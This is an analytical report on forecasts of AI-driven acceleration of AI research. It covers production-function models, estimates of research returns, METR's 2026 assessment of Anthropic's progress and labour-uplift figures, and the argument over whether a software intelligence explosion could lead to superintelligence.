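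| Production function | Output with 10× labour | Output with 1,000× labour | Time to a sixfold gain with 10× labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 3.5× | 45× | 3.4 months |
| In between | 2.0× | 2.2× | 6.1 months |
| Scarcer input sets the pace | 1× | 1× | 12 months |

The choice of function matters most when labour grows by a very large factor, as it would if AI systems took over research. Redwood Research trusts its formula only for increases below about thirtyfold, so the 45-fold figure is particularly uncertain.

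Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the models that researchers were trying to improve also grew. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. On that assumption the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that labour can hardly replace experiments.

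The study had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for experiment compute. It assumed that each company's experiments always used a third as much compute as its training runs, which is far from the 90% estimate for OpenAI. A constant error in this ratio would not bias the results, but a change in the true ratio over time could. The risk of bias is especially high in the second version, where a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

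So the answer depends on whether small experiments can predict results at larger scale well enough. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve these extrapolations. But the more a method depends on scale, the less a small test reveals about it. For example, a researcher who compared the Transformer with the LSTM only at tiny sizes would have badly underestimated the Transformer.

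### Diminishing returns

Research has diminishing returns when each further gain takes more research than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI developers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. These gains can't be made again, so later researchers have to find harder ones.

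Forecasters describe the strength of this effect with a number *r*, where each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. Suppose *r* is 1 and the field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work. Doubling efficiency takes another 1,000 researcher-years, the next doubling takes 2,000, and the one after that takes 4,000. With a constant workforce, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Efficiency has kept rising steadily because companies have rapidly increased both staff and experiment compute.

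Cunningham and colleagues assume that these research inputs have roughly tripled each year. If efficiency has also tripled each year, *r* is 1. If it has risen sixfold, *r* is 1.6, and if it has risen tenfold, *r* is 2.1. Uncertainty about the rate of progress therefore makes the returns on research uncertain too. Tadepalli's central estimate of *r* is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If larger training runs caused much of the measured progress, all these estimates attribute too much of it to research, and the true value of *r* is lower.

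Returns may also fall faster for AI researchers than for people. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People paid about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell more slowly. Large numbers of researchers might also struggle to divide their work and combine the results, a limit that Phil Trammell examines in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

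### Which answers lead to early and late dates

Suppose a milestone is five years away on current trends, but growth in compute now falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year. The table shows how long the milestone would take under different assumptions about algorithms. Unless noted otherwise, algorithmic efficiency was rising threefold a year before the slowdown.

| What happens to algorithmic progress | Years to the milestone |
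|---|---|
| It slows in proportion to compute | 17 |
| It continues at threefold a year | 8.3 |
| It continues at tenfold a year, having been tenfold before | 6.8 |
| Labour rises tenfold, but the scarcer input sets the pace | 8.3 |
| Labour rises tenfold, with the in-between function | 4.8 |
| Labour rises tenfold, with the Cobb-Douglas function | 2.9 |

The last three rows hold the supply of experiment compute fixed, and none of the rows includes additional diminishing returns. Faster research would use up the easier discoveries sooner, so 2.9 years is too optimistic unless labour keeps growing. Whether AI researchers could provide that growth on fixed compute depends on further assumptions about automation.

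The latest dates for superintelligence follow from assuming that algorithmic progress depends on scale and that labour cannot replace experiments. Someone who holds both views should expect a slowdown in chips to delay superintelligence by a decade or more, even if AI does most of the research. The earliest dates require AI labour to be plentiful and able to make up for scarce experiments. While training runs are still growing quickly, a forecast of 2027 or 2028 depends less on whether algorithms need scale than on how much a sudden increase in AI labour can achieve with existing chips.

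## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI's effect on AI research can be measured in two ways. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up researchers' own work. Overall acceleration is the factor by which total AI progress, including the gains from larger training runs, exceeds its historical rate. A researcher who works ten times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, so overall acceleration is much smaller than the labour uplift that causes it. In autumn 2026, the leading estimate of overall acceleration at Anthropic was about 2. Estimates of labour uplift ranged from 1.3, based on a survey at OpenAI, to 12, based on polls of Anthropic's staff.

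### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on overall acceleration. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

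Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. The team said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made nearly two years of progress at its old pace in one year. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these versions fitted the data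 about equally well, so the scores alone are only weak evidence for 1.9 over, say, 1.5.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders have not seen. METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sceptic looking only at public models could say that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend. They also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (the technical report that accompanies a model).

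When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's older models understated their ability, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure may be misleading. METR did not determine which explanation is right. It also warned that the strongest models now answer most questions on many of these tests correctly, which makes further progress harder to measure.

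### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and became less important later.

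Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. The acceleration therefore still comes mostly from people who work with AI, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested AI might soon make such contributions on its own.

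Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to verify.

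Bot Mutiny lists two other limits on the assessment. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague review that person's work. The 80% is the judgement of well-informed visitors rather than a measurement, though these facts do not suggest that METR was wrong.

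Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its progress have risen during the year. In April it said that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace. In August it published a document saying that AI had still not doubled it. A private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2x, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

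In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

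The company and METR relied on much of the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The results surprised some outsiders who had studied the question closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### From doubled progress to labour uplift

Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. The calculation has three steps.

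Cotra's estimate starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute did not speed up, so algorithms had to supply all the extra progress. If compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. At twice that pace, it would grow 144-fold (12 × 12) a year. Compute would still contribute a factor of 4, leaving 36 for algorithms. Algorithms would take 3.3 years to improve 36-fold at their old rate, so doubling the overall pace requires them to advance 3.3 times as fast. If efficiency normally rose tenfold a year, the same calculation would give 2.6. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

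To calculate the labour needed for those gains, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas production function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up. Algorithmic progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast therefore needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Using Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, instead of 0.5, would change the range to 3.5 to 7.4 times.

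The last step allows for diminishing returns. Suppose that each gain takes twice as much research effort as the one before and that a company doubles its effort every year, so it makes one gain a year. To make two gains in the first year, it needs 3 times its normal effort (1 + 2 instead of 1). To make two more in the second year, it needs 6 times that year's normal effort (4 + 8 instead of 2). The help from AI therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Since Anthropic's progress had been fast for several months, Cotra raises the required uplift to perhaps 10, but calls this very uncertain.

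An uplift of 10 means that AI helps as much as if every researcher could think, read, write and hold meetings ten times as fast, which is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff. Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift for Mythos Preview in the spring, and Redwood Research, which uses the same definition, considered even that very unlikely.

The weakest assumption in the derivation is probably that experiment compute stayed on trend, because the answer changes a lot without it. In Cotra's formula, labour multiplied by experiment compute has to rise 4- to 9-fold, or about 10-fold after diminishing returns. Any growth in compute above its trend reduces the labour required:

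| Experiment compute | Labour uplift at first | After diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 4–9 | 10 |
| Twice its trend level | 2–4.5 | 5 |
| Above trend by the same factor as labour | 2–3 | About 3 |

### What researchers report about themselves

Anthropic's staff gave a figure close to Cotra's 10. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to report how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average reached about 12 in October. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the 10 is a derived figure that could easily be 5 or 15, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

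People are poor judges of their own productivity. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about 20%. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is no guide to the effect of current tools, but developers may well still misjudge how much AI helps them. METR could not simply repeat the experiment, because developers had become too reluctant to work without AI.

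Accurate reports of speed can also mislead, because AI makes some tasks so quick that people take on work they would never have bothered with before. A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times as fast, but the chart may add very little to the project. METR's May 2026 survey of AI use, which covered a wide range of engineers and researchers, had separate questions on speed and on value to a worker's team or managers. The average reported uplift was around 2.

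Anthropic's formal surveys have had problems too. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was *low*, so its self-reports have not always erred towards exaggeration.

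Tadepalli suspects that asking people for a multiple encourages high answers. People who report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing. Tadepalli used AI to finish a review of METR's assessment in eight hours, a task that would probably have taken a working week without it. Tadepalli does not think this fivefold gain applies to the rest of the job.

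### Whether more experiments explain the speed-up

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November he doubted that AI labour explained most of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. If Anthropic used twice as much experiment compute as its trend implied, Redwood Research's model predicts that progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no extra AI help. That would explain about a quarter of the speedup if progress became 1.9 times as fast, or more than half if it became 1.4 times as fast.

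Anthropic also had a good reason to buy or reassign chips for research. Once AI lets researchers set up ten experiments in the time that one used to take, chips to run those experiments become more valuable, so a sensible company would add experiment compute along with the labour. Tadepalli (2026) makes this argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. If labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, Redwood Research's formula attributes 55% of their combined effect to labour and 45% to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute.

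Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", as quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument. The main caveat, also from Barlark, is that Tadepalli assumes a constant price for extra compute, but Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Tadepalli thinks this increase is too steep, and would be shocked if a leading company did not constantly reconsider how it divides its compute.

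There is little direct evidence on either side. In *Updates from METR report*, published ten days before Tadepalli's first objections, Davidson (2026) wrote that labour growth had accelerated but compute growth had not, and gave no figures for experiments. METR reported that it foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. That could mean researchers need few extra chips, or that Anthropic can give them as many as they want.

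Public data could settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, including how companies allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Regular figures could show whether experiment compute has grown faster than before, which a single snapshot cannot.

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic added experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. If so, neither the faster work nor the extra experiments would have happened without AI, so one could reasonably credit AI with both. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% might then be compatible.

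How much of the speedup comes from AI labour, rather than from chips moved from customers to research, matters for forecasts. AI labour can keep growing as models improve, but once a company has no more chips to move, its experiment compute can grow no faster than its total compute. If much of the past year's acceleration came from reassigned chips, further acceleration will be harder to achieve in the next year.

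Davidson points out that if progress has doubled and AI labour did not cause it, research must be yielding more progress per unit of effort than before, which also favours shorter timelines. This weakens the sceptical case somewhat, though it does not quite answer Tadepalli, who attributes the progress to more effort of another kind. It does apply to anyone who accepts METR's headline figure and doubts that either labour or experiments grew much faster.

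### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

For its 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies a labour uplift of about 1.3.

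The compute figure is easy to reproduce with Redwood Research's formula. A team that keeps 70% of its experiment compute produces 0.7^0.45, or 85%, as much research. To make up for the loss, its members have to work 1.34 times as fast. For headcount, Tadepalli's numbers fit a rule in which making everyone *s* times as fast is worth as much as having *s*² times as many people. The same assumptions show what larger uplifts would imply:

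| Labour uplift | Share of researchers worth giving up to keep AI | Share of experiment compute worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 3 | 89% | 74% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

Tadepalli considers the row for an uplift of 7 absurd and suspects that Anthropic's researchers would agree. It is hard to believe that the company would rather lose 98 of every 100 researchers than its best models. But the row for an uplift of 3 also looks extreme, even though other evidence makes that uplift plausible. Perhaps people underrate how much they depend on AI, or perhaps the formula is unreliable for such large changes. Redwood Research trusts it only within limits, and nobody has observed a laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its staff.

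The figure of 1.3 also understates the total effect of AI, because OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, a further speedup of 1.3 times would bring the total to about 2 times. The answers also came from another company and, like the Slack polls, are opinions. But when people are asked about giving up colleagues or chips, they have to compare AI with something whose value they know, which is an advantage.

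If the uplift implied by OpenAI's survey is right, AI labour would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be higher, but not by much.

### Google DeepMind's return

Tadepalli's remaining objection is that if better internal models were the main source of progress, the companies that had them should have pulled away from the rest. Google DeepMind seemed to be falling behind in spring 2026, when its best-known recent model was Gemini 3.5 Flash and its rivals had Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro. But by November its Gemini 4 models were again among the strongest. Tadepalli adds that DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

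Public rankings are fair evidence against an extreme speedup at one company alone. A developer that progressed twice as fast for a year would gain a full year on a rival still moving at the old pace, and the rankings show no such gap. But DeepMind's researchers also use AI, and Google has enormous amounts of compute, so it could have caught up with a smaller speedup and more experiments. Anthropic may also still be ahead with unreleased models, as Tadepalli accepts.

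### What Anthropic's code implies

Code output can be measured without relying on engineers' estimates of their own speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day into the company's working software as they had in 2021–2024. AI now writes more than 80% of the code they merge, according to Tom's Hardware. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without accounting for quality.

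In the same data release, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Results like these explain why researchers feel so much faster, but they concern the part of research that is easiest to specify and grade. Anthropic published these unaudited results days after it filed to go public.

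Thomas Kwa, also of METR, used the merged code to estimate labour uplift. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI does not help with the rest of their work. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, 8 times as much code then multiplies research output per person by 8^0.5, or 2.83. This estimate hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other, but it falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

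The main doubt is whether a line of code is still as useful as it was. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is close to 2. People also use AI to write programs that they would never have written by hand and that contribute little to research. However, if AI made the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast, the estimated uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and other METR staff disagree with it.

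This estimate seems more trustworthy than the Slack polls or Cotra's derivation because it starts from something Anthropic can count. But it covers the second quarter, before the company had its autumn models. Code per person had risen from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter and 8 times in the second, so the uplift in October was probably higher.

### The range that fits the evidence

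The table converts the labour estimates into overall acceleration so they can be compared with METR's result. It uses Redwood Research's formula and the earlier range of 44–62% for the share of effective compute growth that normally comes from algorithms. The calculation keeps experiment compute on trend and leaves out diminishing returns.

| Labour uplift | Basis | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
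| 1.3 | OpenAI researchers' trade-offs, compared with an older model | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | Kwa, from merged code | 1.3–1.4 |
| 5 | Cotra's formula with twice the experiment compute | 1.6–1.9 |
| 10 | Cotra | 2.1–2.6 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff polls | 2.3–2.8 |

With 80% of the extra speed credited to AI, METR's two benchmark results of 1.4 and 1.9 mean that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. By the same formula, this requires a labour uplift of between 2 and 6. Diminishing returns would raise that range, and extra experiment compute would lower it. Kwa's estimate for the spring falls near the lower end, which makes sense if the uplift has grown since. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for only 44% of the extra speed, AI has made progress 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

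The evidence therefore seems to best support an uplift of 2 to 6 at Anthropic in October 2026. An uplift of 10 is possible, but only if progress really did double, AI caused nearly all of the increase, and experiment compute stayed on trend. An uplift as low as 1.3 is hard to reconcile with an eightfold rise in merged code, even if that rise is heavily discounted. There is much less evidence about other companies, and forecasters who apply Anthropic's figures to the whole industry are assuming that its competitors benefit as much.

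Even the middle of this range is a large change from a year or two earlier, when METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

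## From automated AI research to superintelligence

People still direct the research that AI is speeding up. Forecasters who expect superintelligence by 2030 mostly think that AI will soon do this research without them, and that progress will then accelerate sharply. Patel, for example, expects automation to compress so much progress into a single year that AI matches the best experts in every field soon afterwards. The argument for such a fast takeoff has five premises:

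1. AI systems become able to do all of AI research.
2. Better AI then improves research faster than further gains become harder to find.
3. A shortage of computing power for experiments does not hold the research back.
4. Skill at AI research extends to other fields.
5. Learning those fields takes little data that someone has to gather slowly in the outside world.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, AI improves faster and faster on roughly the same chips. This is the software-only singularity that Erdil thinks is unlikely, and many researchers call it a software intelligence explosion. Reaching superintelligence also requires premises 4 and 5. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should therefore give the whole argument only a 33% chance.

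If a premise fails, superintelligence may still arrive, but more slowly. Genewein and colleagues describe three routes to it besides self-improvement: larger training runs, a new kind of AI, and large groups of AIs that work together.

### Full automation

Full automation is harder to reach than the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, because a company could prefer its AIs to the world's best human researchers and still need people for a few tasks. AI is moving quickly toward full automation. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Extrapolating METR's time horizons, they tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build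 its own successor by the end of 2028.

The main reason for doubt is that test results may not carry over to real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal results. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company describes its agents' performance as uneven.

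A gap of this kind might only delay automation. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 15 months at the recent rate of one every three months, or about three years at the older rate of one every seven months. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Although four months is a short period, the error in extrapolations from benchmarks will grow each year if the slower growth continues.

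The last few tasks that need people could limit how much AI speeds up research. If people still had to do 10% of the work, research would go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model in which such tasks do not prevent an intelligence explosion if companies automate them quickly enough. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

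### Why *r* decides whether progress accelerates

Once AI does all the research, the size of the research workforce depends on how many AIs a company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per research task lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of some 20 million researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's AI.

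Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But each improvement takes more work than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns parameter *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose a company has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years of work, its AIs add 1,000 more each year, and its stock of chips is fixed. If *r* is 1, doubling efficiency takes another 1,000 researcher-years, or one year. The chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 2,000 researcher-years, which the larger workforce also finishes in a year, so efficiency keeps doubling every year.

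If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles when cumulative research rises by only 41%. The first doubling takes 414 researcher-years, or five months. The second takes 586 researcher-years, but twice as many researchers finish it in three and a half months. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency doubles only when cumulative research quadruples. The first doubling takes three years and the second six.

| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
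|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years | About 3,000 years |
| 0.8 | 17 months | 20 months | 23 months | 34 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 9 months | 8 months | 7 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 5 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 1.4 years |

For simplicity, the table assumes that the workforce grows only at the end of each doubling, and that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below. Even near this threshold, a 1,000-fold gain takes 34 years if *r* is 0.8 but five years if it is 1.2.

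### How well anyone knows *r*

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most cited estimates, which cover three areas of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but two of the 90% intervals extend well below it, to 0.73 and 0.38. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 is barely above the threshold.

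Chan and colleagues use the averages from these estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. They start from today's pace, at which better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as now.

The 17-month estimate is less reliable than the direction of change. The calculation uses a second parameter, λ, which describes how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Its average estimate is 1.40, which means doubling the workforce would raise output 2.6-fold. Most economists would expect less than a doubling, because large teams duplicate each other's work. With the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 3.7 years if λ is 0.5.

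A more serious problem is that larger training runs probably caused some of the progress that these estimates credit to research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says it is possible that algorithms would improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve *r*, lowering the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, entirely below the threshold. The essay defends the idea of an intelligence explosion but acknowledges that this could plausibly prevent one.

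Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the authors who published papers in each area. If researchers in neighbouring areas contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate is wrong, and nobody knows in which direction. The estimates also concern the efficiency of *training* AI, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of *running* AI.

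Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates ignore gains made after the main training stage, such as teaching models to use tools. They also count researchers without regard to quality. If a million mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, smarter AI adds more to research than the formula accounts for.

A shortage of suitable training data could lower the returns on research once AI is better than people. Companies now improve their data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their skills, but no human expert can demonstrate a superhuman skill. AI also learned today's methods from millions of explanations and programs written by people, and no such material will exist for methods that AI invents. Forethought calls the second problem a "paradigm tax". The author expects both problems to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make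 each step harder by about the same amount. If every doubling took 50% longer, for example, Chan and colleagues' 17 months would become 26, but each doubling would still be faster than the last.

This reply depends on the handicap staying constant. If the handicap grew by about 31% with each doubling, it would cancel the acceleration. Forethought's author would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, but has no measurements to support this.

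### Experiments and the strength of the loop

The formula for *r* leaves out experiments, which AI researchers would need as much as human researchers do. If the number of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

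Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling labour while experiment compute stays fixed produces only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as much research. Progress then accelerates only if *r*, which measures the returns to labour and experiments combined, is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Of the values of *r* implied by Cunningham and colleagues' growth figures, only the one for tenfold yearly efficiency gains (2.1) is high enough. If labour cannot replace experiments at all, progress does not accelerate at any value of *r*.

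Better algorithms might solve this problem by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips could run more of them. This works if small experiments remain informative. But if experiments have to grow along with the best models, Whitfill and Wu's analysis implies that efficiency gains do not help, because a company would use the same gains to train a better model and would then need larger experiments to improve on it.

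Cunningham and colleagues used their own model, from September 2026, to examine whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour and compute stopped growing. On past trends, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. For progress to keep accelerating, that gain has to increase research effort by at least 1%, or 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under the model, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet this condition.

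Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% a point compounded over 16 points. On these figures, the loop had a little over half the strength it needed. Even this overstates its strength, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high, and because labour is only one input to research.

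But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the average gain over those eight would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also expect that AI will help some parts of research much more than others, so progress could come in spurts. Suppose a company's training has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient but cannot improve the other. The total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if the improved stage needed no compute at all, the company would still need 50 units for the other.

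Training also takes time. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but a large training run currently lasts three months or more. To keep up that pace, companies would have to improve existing models without retraining them or find ways to train much faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows mathematically that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time per loop rapidly approaches zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without meeting that condition.

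### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reaches a more sceptical conclusion from the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Given the 15% threshold, his estimate implies that one more point of capability currently adds only about 1.5–3% to research effort.

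Naam's figure is lower than Cunningham and colleagues' 9%, but it fits the evidence on labour uplift fairly well. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers two to six times as productive, Redwood Research's formula implies 1.5 to 2.7 times as much research. That is a gain of about 2% to 6% per point over 16 points, so the loop would have to be 2.5 to 6.5 times stronger. The autumn models that produced this uplift probably scored more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would bring the result closer to Naam's.

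He also thinks that impressive results in AI bring sharply diminishing returns, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. The last point agrees with Cotra's calculation, in which the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain a faster pace. Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's findings at Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, are good evidence against that.

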